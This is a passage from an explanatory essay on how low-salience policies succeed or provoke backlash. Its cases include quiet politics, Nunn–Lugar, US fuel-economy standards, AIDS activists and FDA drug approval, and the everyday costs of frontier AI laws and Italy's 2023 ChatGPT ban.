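Another answer is for elected politicians to choose the goal and delegate only the means. In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Dutch law does something similar for flooding, a rare disaster. Since 2017 it has required that nobody living behind a dike face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. Parliament chose that number, and engineers work out how high and strong each dike must be.

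## Policies that succeed without public attention

Probably few Dutch voters could name their country's flood standard, and the engineers who apply it seldom have to defend it. Many other risk policies also get little public attention or challenge, and the few people who follow them settle the details among themselves.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policymaking that gets little public attention. In a 2011 book he studied who shapes the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan. His main finding, in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2012), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

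When few voters follow an issue, politicians gain little by taking it up and tend to defer to people who understand it. On business regulation, those people often work for the companies concerned. They lobby officials and sit on the working groups that draft the rules. Understanding Society's book review *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of Britain's Cadbury Committee, where senior managers helped write the code of good practice for companies like their own.

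Public attention weakens the advantage of business because politicians start to worry about what voters think. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that groups with less money can win if they get the media to cover their issue. Swiss business, for example, lost a national vote on executive pay even though it was united. Quiet politics can also serve other groups, such as powerful Danish unions, so it could help safety experts if they are as well organised as the industry they want to regulate.

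Evidence from the European Union partly supports Culpepper. *When and why does business lose* covers the positions of more than 1,000 outside groups on 70 laws the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business did worse overall than citizens' groups, but it could protect its interests when few groups were in conflict or the European Parliament had a limited role. Low conflict between lobbies probably often goes with low public attention, but the two are not the same.

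Public attention doesn't guarantee a new law either. Culpepper and Taeku Lee have since written *Billionaire Backlash*, a book on corporate scandals. The Niskanen Center's interview with them, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, describes the record of policy change after scandals as mixed, especially in the United States.

### Secret Congress

In Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021), Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias similarly argue that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't watching. When a well-known bill passes, the president looks successful, which hurts the other party. A member of that party who votes for the bill may then face a primary challenger. Few members face that risk when they vote for a little-known bill.

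As evidence, Bazelon and Yglesias list substantial laws that got little coverage. Under Barack Obama, a divided government rewrote federal school policy, authorised $305 billion for transport and banned plastic microbeads in cosmetics. Under Donald Trump, Congress put $35 billion into clean energy research and ordered cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Bazelon and Yglesias point out that nobody called this a climate bill. A decade earlier, a much more prominent emissions trading plan had collapsed in the Senate.

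The list contains only successes. Members introduce more than 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress and pass a few hundred, so most unnoticed bills fail. Reverse causation is also possible, since reporters prefer conflict and may ignore a bill because both parties like it.

Frances Lee's research is better evidence. She found that the parties move further apart on an issue when the president champions it. That fits Bazelon and Yglesias's explanation, although presidents may also choose issues on which the parties already differ. *The Best-Kept Secret in Washington* (Kosar and Guida, 2026) applies the phrase to the current Congress.

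### Securing Soviet weapons

In August 1991 hard-line communists held the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, under house arrest for three days. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was in Moscow at the time. He came home convinced that the Soviet Union was finished and that thousands of nuclear weapons might soon be under nobody's clear control.

According to *Traits of contributors to a significant policy success*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nunn and a colleague in the House then proposed a bill that combined money for securing the weapons with humanitarian aid. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and some senators told Nunn that they couldn't defend the bill in a one-minute sound bite. The two men withdrew it.

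Nunn then turned to Richard Lugar, a Republican senator and a friend. Both belonged to a Carnegie Corporation committee on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Carnegie, a private foundation, had spent nine years bringing American and Soviet scientists together with politicians, so the senators already had experts and a plan. At a breakfast on 21 November, the physicist Ash Carter presented a report to a group of senators on where the Soviet weapons were. Within weeks the Senate approved the new bill by 86 votes to 8.

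According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, the law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its existing budget. That was about $1.60 for each American and less than 0.2% of the year's defence spending. The programme needed no new tax, and no industry or region lost enough to organise against it. The senators had also stopped using the word "aid", which voters disliked. The public had not asked for the programme and might well have rejected it if pollsters had described it as aid.

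The programme grew, and by 2013 several US departments were together spending about $1.65 billion a year on this kind of work. Gloria Duffy, who ran the programme in its early years, credits it with eliminating 2,650 missiles and bombers and helping to dismantle more than 11,000 warheads. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory. The Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act* argued that much of the early money went to projects that did little to stop weapons spreading, such as housing for former Soviet officers. It is hard to say how much the spending improved safety.

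American voters never seriously threatened the programme. Its work in Russia ended after Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Russian Federation FactSheet* (2022). Lawfare reported that in 2025 the Pentagon asked the agencies responsible for biological and chemical threats to plan for cuts ranging from 25% to complete closure.

### Fuel standards instead of fuel taxes

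Americans were well aware of the oil crisis of 1973, when Arab producers stopped selling to the United States and prices soared. Congress could get drivers to use less fuel by taxing it or by requiring carmakers to sell more efficient cars. Many of President Gerald Ford's advisers wanted a tax of up to 30 cents a gallon, with most of the money going back to consumers. The federal tax was then 4 cents.

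The designs differed greatly in how visible they made the cost. A car that got 12.5 miles per gallon and covered 10,000 miles a year burned 800 gallons. A tax of 30 cents per gallon would have cost its driver $240 a year, or $4.50 on every 15-gallon purchase. A proposed tax on "gas guzzlers" would have cost the buyer $1,000 once, at the dealer's. Under a fuel-economy standard, the driver would see no charge. The carmaker must meet an average across the cars it sells or pay a fine, which for many years was $5.50 per car for each 0.1 mile per gallon it fell short, or $55 per car for a full mile per gallon. It could spread the fine, like the cost of better engines, over its prices.

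Knittel (2014), in *The Political Economy of Gasoline Taxes*, examined newspapers and polls from the 1970s. The House rejected the gas guzzler tax by 235 votes to 166 but approved fuel economy standards by 306 to 86. Carmakers did not fight the standards hard, partly because they were weaker than the tax and partly because the industry had already won delays to pollution rules by citing their cost. The standards became law in 1975 and applied from the 1978 model year.

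Knittel doubts that the standards won because their cost was hidden. The public preferred rationing and taxes on inefficient vehicles, whose costs were easy to see, to a higher fuel tax. Opponents of the fuel tax mostly argued that it would hurt low-paid workers and rural drivers, much as the French yellow vests did four decades later. Hiding the cost probably helped the standards last, but fairness and the strength of the measure seem to have mattered more in 1975.

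The cost of fuel economy standards is less visible than that of a fuel tax, but it is also larger. In *Raising Gas Taxes Beats Boosting CAFE Standards* (2013), a blog post, the economist Donald Marron recalls that people in White House meetings would chuckle whenever someone suggested a fuel tax. He calls the standards incredibly inefficient because they affect only new cars and, by making each mile cheaper, give people no reason to drive less. He cites an estimate by Valerie Karplus of MIT and her team that standards cost the economy at least six times as much as a fuel tax that saves the same amount of fuel.

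Fuel economy standards lasted for decades, although regulators relaxed them in the 1980s when oil became cheap. The federal fuel tax, by contrast, has stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 and has lost more than half its value to inflation.

### Few defenders

In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum fine for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero. Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars* (2025) notes that the rest of the law, including the standards, stayed in place. General Motors had paid $128.2 million in fines for 2016 and 2017. Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025) reports that the carmaker Stellantis and the Detroit companies' trade group supported the proposal.

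The fines did have organised defenders. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* records that 13 states and two environmental groups sued in 2019, when the first Trump administration refused to raise them. Such lawsuits can make an agency follow the law, but they can do little when Congress changes it. Drivers, who gained from lower fuel bills, had no reason to know the fines existed. In September 2026 the administration also weakened the standards themselves. CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* puts the expected average for 2031 at 34.9 miles per gallon, down from 50.4.

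The same 2025 law dismantled much of the Inflation Reduction Act, Joe Biden's main climate law. This case is a harder test of whether unnoticed policies lack defenders. The 2022 Act relied on tax credits for clean energy and required households to give up almost nothing. Its supporters expected new factories to win over Republican districts, which received most of the investment. But in a Washington Post poll a year after the Act passed, about seven in ten Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it.

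The investment did create some defenders. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect the credits, but only two House Republicans voted against the final bill that July. The credit for buying an electric car ended within three months, and new wind and solar projects got tight deadlines. Credits for nuclear power, battery storage and carbon capture largely survived. This suggests that organised industries protected their benefits better than scattered households did, though Republicans already preferred nuclear power to wind.

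The Act is an imperfect test because it did not pass quietly. Every Republican in Congress voted against it, so politicians knew it as a Democratic law, while many of the people it helped hardly knew about it. The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, was just as partisan. When Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017, millions of people knew what they stood to lose, support for the law rose, and repeal failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. Hospitals and doctors also lobbied to keep it, but the comparison still suggests that public awareness of a benefit can protect a law that one party strongly opposes.

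### When people find out

People can also mistake a little-known policy for a secret one. The Nunn–Lugar programme expanded into biological safety, and from 2005 it paid for work at laboratories in Ukraine, mostly on animal and human diseases. When Russia invaded in 2022, its officials claimed that the United States had been funding biological weapons there. The Pentagon said in a fact sheet on 11 March that it had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites.

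Four years later, Tulsi Gabbard, then Trump's director of national intelligence, announced that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. In her office's press release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she said officials had "knowingly withheld" this from the public. Many of the laboratories had ties to the threat reduction programme, according to bne IntelliNews' *Gabbard's overseas biolab probe revives debate over US-funded research in Ukraine*.

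Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) cites the 2022 fact sheet and a contractor's 2019 report that openly set out the research plans for Ukraine. The magazine is right that the funding was not secret. But hardly anyone had read those documents, so many people first heard of the laboratories from someone accusing the government of hiding them.

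### Insiders and campaigners in AI safety

People who worry about catastrophic harm from AI disagree about whether to work quietly with governments and companies or to rouse the public. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defended responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. He thought a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, but argued that voluntary policies would make effective regulation more likely. The next year he became head of AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

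In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. These voluntary agreements needed no vote in Congress and cost the public almost nothing. They also survived a change of president. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, but both companies were still working with it that autumn. The weakness of such agreements, as Culpepper would predict, is that a company can refuse to sign if it dislikes the terms.

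Chip export controls had more force. In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, founded a think tank at Georgetown University with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk. Its analysts studied how few countries can make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Matheny joined the White House in 2021, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The direct cost fell on a few companies, chiefly Nvidia. Like Nunn–Lugar, the controls served a national security goal that both parties already shared, so they are weak evidence on whether insiders could win rules that Washington did not already want.

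The controls also proved easy to loosen. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales to China of a weaker chip, Nvidia's H20, then reversed itself that summer after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip. Few voters had followed the issue closely enough to object.

Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, argued for public campaigning in her 2023 essay *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*. She wrote that the field had neglected ordinary people, who already leaned towards caution, and that outside pressure makes insiders' requests look moderate. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture were harsher in *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023). They accused people who privately wanted to halt the most dangerous research of endorsing milder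 measures to seem reasonable, and argued that this misled politicians and the public about how worried experts are.

Insiders can argue that attention might turn AI safety into a party issue, as Lee's research suggests it could if a president took up the cause. But AI companies have the greatest advantage when the public isn't paying attention, because they employ many of the experts and can pay for lobbying. No domestic industry stood to lose from Nunn and Lugar's bill, but the richest AI developers would lose from rules that slowed them down, so insiders probably need some public pressure to get such rules passed. Support is already high, so the pressure would have to raise the priority that voters give the issue.

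Working quietly can also lead to damaging exposure, as it did for the biological laboratories. In October 2023 Politico reported that a group with funding from Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The group had described these fellowships on its own website, but the article presented the fellows as a billionaire-backed network that had taken over Washington.

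The British campaign group ControlAI works both privately and publicly. Its staff brief members of parliament in private meetings, tell them openly that they fear AI could cause human extinction, and publish the names of those who sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Signing is easy for a politician, though, and does not commit them to vote for a particular bill.

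## Backlash against caution: AIDS activists and the FDA

On 11 October 1988, protesters surrounded the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, because they thought it was too careful. Many of them had AIDS or had friends who were dying of it, and doctors had only one approved drug against HIV, the virus that causes it.

### How the United States approved drugs

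The FDA owed much of its power to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. According to *New Rules for New Drugs*, both houses of Congress passed the resulting 1962 law unanimously. The law required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, whereas previously they could sell it unless the FDA objected. Epstein (1996) points out in *Impure Science*, a history of AIDS research and activism, that the law also led the FDA to demand formal proof that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety.

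Companies usually gathered this proof in three phases. In phase 1, researchers checked safety and dosage on a few people. In phase 2 they tested whether the drug worked, and in phase 3 they confirmed the result on a larger group. In the most trusted trials, researchers randomly assigned patients to get the drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), and neither patients nor doctors knew who had which. The process typically took six to eight years.

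### Visible and invisible mistakes

| Mistake | People it hurts | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a harmful drug | Patients who take it | Doctors, reporters, lawyers and Congress |
| Delaying a good drug | Patients who die or get worse while they wait | Usually nobody |
| Approving a useless drug | Patients who take it instead of something better | Nobody, unless researchers run a good trial |

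Patients who die while a good drug is under review die of a disease they already had, and their families seldom learn that the drug might have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals but, as far as he could find, none about a failure to approve one.

An invented example shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people before doctors notice. Another year of trials would settle the question. Approving the drug now would lead to 200 deaths on average (10% of 2,000), while waiting would lead to 900 (90% of 1,000), so the FDA should approve it. But suppose officials are blamed for every death the drug causes and for only one in ten of the deaths that delay causes. They can then expect blame for 200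 deaths if they approve the drug and 90 if they wait, so they wait. They would approve it only if they expected blame for more than two in nine (200/900) of the deaths from delay.

*Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, centres on the agency's reputation. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that concern for its reputation makes the FDA cautious under some conditions and flexible under others. In an earlier study of 450 drugs, he found that the FDA acted faster when the disease got more news coverage and had richer patient groups. Publicity and organised patients both make it more likely that somebody will blame the agency for a delay.

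### Patients who could count the cost

Many gay men in New York and San Francisco knew dozens of people with AIDS, and they already had newspapers and political groups. In May 1986 John James, a former computer programmer, warned in his newsletter *AIDS Treatment News* that a promising drug called AZT might be two years from reaching patients. Because deaths were doubling every year, he concluded that a two-year delay would cause three-quarters of all the deaths in the epidemic. If 20,000 people died in the last year before a treatment arrived, for example, about 10,000 would have died the year before and almost 10,000 in all the earlier years combined. He was assuming that AZT would stop people dying, which nobody yet knew.

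Researchers ended the phase 2 trial of AZT early, in September 1986, because 19 of the 137 patients on the placebo had died, compared with only one of the 145 on the drug. The FDA approved AZT on 20 March 1987 without a phase 3 trial, two years after laboratory tests first showed that it acted against the virus. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York that month. So the FDA had shown that it could approve a drug quickly before the best-known activist group protested against it.

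Pressure on the FDA continued after AZT became available, because many patients could not tolerate the drug and it cost $8,000 to $10,000 a year. Couriers brought in unapproved drugs from Mexico and Japan, and "buyers clubs" sold them cheaply to patients. In July 1988 the FDA gave way and let people import small amounts of unapproved drugs for their own use.

### From protest to negotiation

Epstein puts the crowd at FDA headquarters that October at more than 1,000, and the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts it at about 1,500. Protesters lay down holding cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about 200 people. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) quotes the activists as wanting the same proof of safety and efficacy, only sooner. Their formal demands went further,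 calling for access to any drug that had passed phase 1, which cannot show that a drug works, and an end to placebo trials.

A week later the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses on phase 2 results, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*. Officials can't have drafted the plan in a week. A deregulation task force under Vice President George Bush had asked for it in August, and the FDA had already approved AZT in much the same way. *Fast Track*, Messner's 2008 thesis on drug regulation, traces many of the AIDS-era reforms to ideas from the 1960s and 1970s, and finds that the FDA had informally let some patients have unapproved drugs since the late 1930s. Carpenter likewise starts his account of the challenge to the FDA with cancer in 1977. The activists therefore probably did more to speed up and widen the reforms than to invent them.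 *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits them with cutting two or more years from the approval process, but the Reagan administration also wanted faster approvals, and nobody can cleanly separate the two influences.

The activists' own ideas mattered most in the design of trials. Few had scientific training. Mark Harrington, who had been writing scripts for a film company, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught newcomers. When activists met FDA officials two weeks after the protest, they raised only about five of their 40 or so demands. By the following summer they had published ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), with 12 principles for testing drugs and proposals for new kinds of trial.

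Officials feared that if patients could get an experimental drug elsewhere, nobody would join a trial and risk getting the placebo. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, answered that restricting access to the drugs was already ruining the trials. Patients lied or paid bribes to get in, pooled their pills so that everyone got some of the real drug, and dropped out if they learned they were on the placebo. People with another source of the drug, he argued, would have no reason to cheat. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, head of the federal institute that ran most AIDS trials, accepted the argument and backed a "parallel track", which gave drugs to patients who could not join a trial. He said that much of the activists' criticism had been "absolutely valid". The fear of empty trials proved exaggerated in at least one case. After the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, in 1991,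 researchers still completed the first of its large trials.

Activists also ran their own trials. In May 1987 a group asked Fauci to recommend inhaled pentamidine, which doctors hoped would prevent the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. He refused because there was no proof that it worked. Patients and doctors in New York then tested it through their own organisation, and doctors in San Francisco ran another trial. In 1989 the FDA approved the drug based on data from these trials, the first time it had relied entirely on community research. Fauci's institute had rated trials of the drug a high priority in February 1987, but did not start recruiting patients until June 1988.

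### Accelerated approval and user fees

In a trial that measures survival, researchers have to wait for people to die. Activists wanted the FDA to rely on a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. They proposed the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. But a drug can improve the marker without helping the patient. FDA officials pointed to drugs that had corrected irregular heartbeats but tripled the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest.

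In 1992 the FDA adopted a compromise called accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate marker, but had to complete a confirmatory trial afterwards, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if the trial failed. The first drug approved this way was ddC, for use with AZT, which the FDA's advisers backed by 8 votes to 3. An activist who voted yes on the panel later explained, in an article for the Treatment Action Group, a New York offshoot of ACT UP, that they did so because new treatments were desperately needed, not because ddC looked effective.

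That year Congress also let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their drugs. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. The median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But Carpenter and two co-authors later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems.

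Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation and *The Wall Street Journal* had campaigned for years to loosen the FDA's rules, and some wanted to repeal the 1962 requirement that drugs be shown to work. Activists welcomed their help on access, while liberal Democrats such as Henry Waxman, the activists' usual allies, worried that the changes would let bad drugs through. Most activists wanted the FDA to keep judging drugs but to do it faster, so they did not join the campaign for repeal.

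### Why some activists wanted stricter trials

In August 1989 researchers stopped a trial of about 1,500 people with symptomless HIV. Over roughly a year, 33 people on the placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on a low dose of AZT. The FDA then approved the drug for people with HIV but no symptoms, which increased the potential American market more than tenfold.

British, Irish and French researchers thought the trial had ended too soon to show whether early treatment lengthened lives, and they kept a similar trial, Concorde, running. In April 1993 they reported that three-year survival was 92% among the 877 people who started AZT at once and 93% among the 872 who were meant to wait until they fell ill. Early treatment had raised CD4 counts but had not kept people healthy or alive for longer. Concorde had weaknesses, as it used twice the dose that had since become standard, and 282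 people in the second group had started AZT before they became ill. But in another trial reported that June, AZT with ddC, the combination the FDA had approved on the basis of CD4 counts, showed no significant advantage over either drug alone.

AZT did help the very sick, and in 1994 another trial showed that it cut the share of babies infected by their mothers from over a quarter to 8%. But the faster rules had led thousands of healthier people to take a toxic drug for a benefit that soon wore off. When the first protease inhibitor, one of a new class of drugs, came up for accelerated approval in 1994, the Treatment Action Group asked for trials with as many as 5,000 patients to find out whether the drugs saved lives. It wanted patients outside the trials to get the drug in the meantime. San Francisco activists accused the New York group of thinking like scientists and forgetting people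 who needed a drug now.

Both sides were partly right. The FDA kept accelerated approval and used it for the new drugs, which worked. By then researchers could measure the amount of virus in the blood, a much better marker than CD4 counts. Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group helped design a trial of one of the drugs, ritonavir. The drug nearly halved deaths within months, which gave doctors the proof they had lacked for AZT. In 1997, after doctors began combining three drugs, American AIDS deaths fell by almost half.

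The AIDS activists later asked for more evidence, which few opponents of a cautious policy do, because both kinds of mistake could harm the same people. A patient could die waiting for a good drug or die taking a useless one. A French motorist, by contrast, paid the full fuel tax and felt almost none of the benefit of lower emissions, so had little reason to help the government design a better tax. The FDA could also meet many of the activists' demands without giving up its purpose, and officials who included patients in their discussions got better trials. Patients now often have a vote on the FDA's advisory committees, according to Grossman's *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient*.

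The comparison with other backlashes is limited, because the FDA's caution was not a new policy. The rules were 25 years old when ACT UP formed, and the new element was a fatal epidemic among people able to organise. Opponents of a new tax can demand its repeal, but returning to the rules of 1961 would have left AIDS patients with no reliable way to tell which drugs worked, so they had to propose something better. American opponents of pandemic rules thought they could do without them, and mostly tried to take powers away from health officials.

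The activists were also unusually well placed. In a survey of ACT UP's New York members, 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done some postgraduate study. They were neither elected nor chosen by lot. Epstein describes a widening gap between the few who mastered the science and the rest of the movement.

### The trials that came late

From 1992 to 2018 the FDA gave accelerated approval to 48 drugs for 57 uses outside cancer, 23 of them for HIV, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. Most of the programme's other approvals were for cancer drugs. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Companies have little to gain from finishing these trials,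 because they are already selling the drugs and the results might show that the drugs don't work.

David Kessler, who ran the FDA in 1992, had promised to put "the genie back in the bottle" if later evidence went against a drug. This promise proved hard to keep. In 1996 the FDA approved midodrine for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. Fourteen years later no trial had confirmed the benefit, and the agency proposed to withdraw the drug. Patients and doctors protested, and midodrine stayed on sale. Withdrawal hurts identifiable people, just as delay had hurt the AIDS patients, and the FDA again gave way to the people affected.

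The most disputed case was aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA's outside advisers voted against it in 2020. Undark's *Will New FDA Rules Help Dial Back Expedited Drugs?* (2023) recounts that the agency then switched it to accelerated approval. The FDA relied on evidence that the drug cleared protein deposits from the brain, although it was unclear whether this helped patients think or remember. The manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. The Alzheimer's Association, which had received money from the manufacturer, had campaigned for approval. Company money alone does not explain its stance, since several AIDS groups took donations from the maker of AZT. An ACT UP veteran argues in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that the AIDS activists soon learned that access to drugs was not enough, and fought just as hard for better trials.

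In December 2022 Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw a drug through a quicker procedure. Kenneth Thorpe objects that small companies often rely on early sales to pay for the confirmatory trial, and says the stricter approach has already delayed two promising cancer drugs. His objection is hard to test because nobody can identify the patients whom earlier approval would have saved.

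The FDA still uses the faster route. *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) reported the most recent case, a blood-cancer drug, in September. The same month, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies the agency had ordered after approving drugs and devices were behind schedule or overdue.

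## What frontier AI rules cost ordinary people

Cautious drug regulation makes sick people wait for treatment, but the first laws on frontier AI place almost no burden on the public. These laws cover developers of the most capable general AI models, and they require a few large companies to write safety plans, test their models and report accidents. They therefore avoid most of the burdens that provoked French drivers and Dutch farmers. Other proposals for controlling AI would burden people considerably more.

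### Three laws and who must obey them

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, and one part applies to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. All three laws identify powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them.

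| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (most powerful general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Companies with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Any company, whatever its revenue |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft |
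| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

The American threshold is about five times the number of calculations that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. In California, a company above both the computing and revenue thresholds must explain how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company that trains such a model but earns less than the revenue threshold only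 has to publish a short report about it.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made one of the few estimates of the work such a law would require of a developer. He prompted several AI models to assess an early version of the RAISE Act as a compliance officer at a company like Meta would. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

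At $200 an hour, the highest of these figures comes to $562,000, or about 0.11% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. If the company passed all of it on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about 2 cents. If the true cost were 20 times higher, the subscription would rise by about 45 cents a month, or $5.40 a year. By comparison, the French fuel tax increase planned for 2019 would have cost a long-distance commuter €84.50 a year.

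Asking AI models is a rough method, and it probably captures the cost of paperwork better than the cost of safety testing or security. The European duties must cost more, because they require a company to do the testing and security work as well as describe it. But the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and testing models for dangerous abilities before any law required it, so a large part of the expense is not new.

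Neither state law lets officials block a model before release. The European Commission, however, can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses serious risks. This power is the only one in the three laws that could suddenly take a familiar product away from millions of people.

### Five proposals ranked by everyday cost

Campaigners, legislators and researchers have proposed much more than reporting and testing. This ranking orders their proposals from least to most burdensome for someone who uses a chatbot at work or at home and has no other stake in the industry.

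| Rank | Proposal | What most people would notice | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and testing | Almost nothing | A few large developers |
| 2 | Limits on open models | Little, unless an app they use depends on one | Small companies, researchers and hobbyists |
| 3 | Delayed or restricted releases | New features that arrive late | Developers, and people waiting for a particular tool |
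| 4 | Identity or age checks | A request for a document or a face scan | Adults who value privacy or lack documents |
| 5 | A pause or ban on advanced development | Little at first, then possibly falling share prices and lost jobs | Investors and people who work in AI or build data centres |

An open model is one whose developer publishes the trained model so that anyone can run and modify it. Safety advocates worry that nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it. Few people run open models directly, so limits on new releases would barely affect most of the public. The companies and programmers who build on these models would lose a lot and know whom to blame, so organised opposition is much more likely than mass anger.

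Europeans have already had to wait for new technology products, mostly because of privacy and competition law. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after it opened to most of the world. Meta's social network Threads arrived five months late, and OpenAI's video generator Sora nearly three months late. Companies and some users complained, but nobody blocked roads in protest. People seldom miss a product they have never used. That could change if AI tools begin to treat diseases, because patients would then have the same reason to object to delays as the AIDS activists had.

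The burden of a pause is the hardest to judge. Existing chatbots would keep working, so for some weeks a pause might bother people less than an identity check. But much of the economy now depends on continued investment in AI. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which is about $5,000 for every American household. If that spending stopped, people who have never used a chatbot could lose wages and pension savings. A ban broad enough to remove existing models would burden people even more, since they would also lose something they use every day.

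### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy is the best example of what happens when a government takes away a chatbot. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a recent data leak and the lack of both an age check and a legal basis for training on personal information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data and a button to confirm their age.

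The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. They compared the daily output of more than 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

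The results changed when the study was extended to more than 36,000 users. During the ban, less experienced Italian programmers wrote slightly more code, and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The early result got more attention, but the later one rests on more data and suggests that losing the tool hurt only some workers.

Investors seem to have expected a larger loss. The accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less during the ban than shares in less exposed Italian companies. The comparison is more reliable because the ban came without warning, but it covers only one month in one stock market, so chance could have played a large part.

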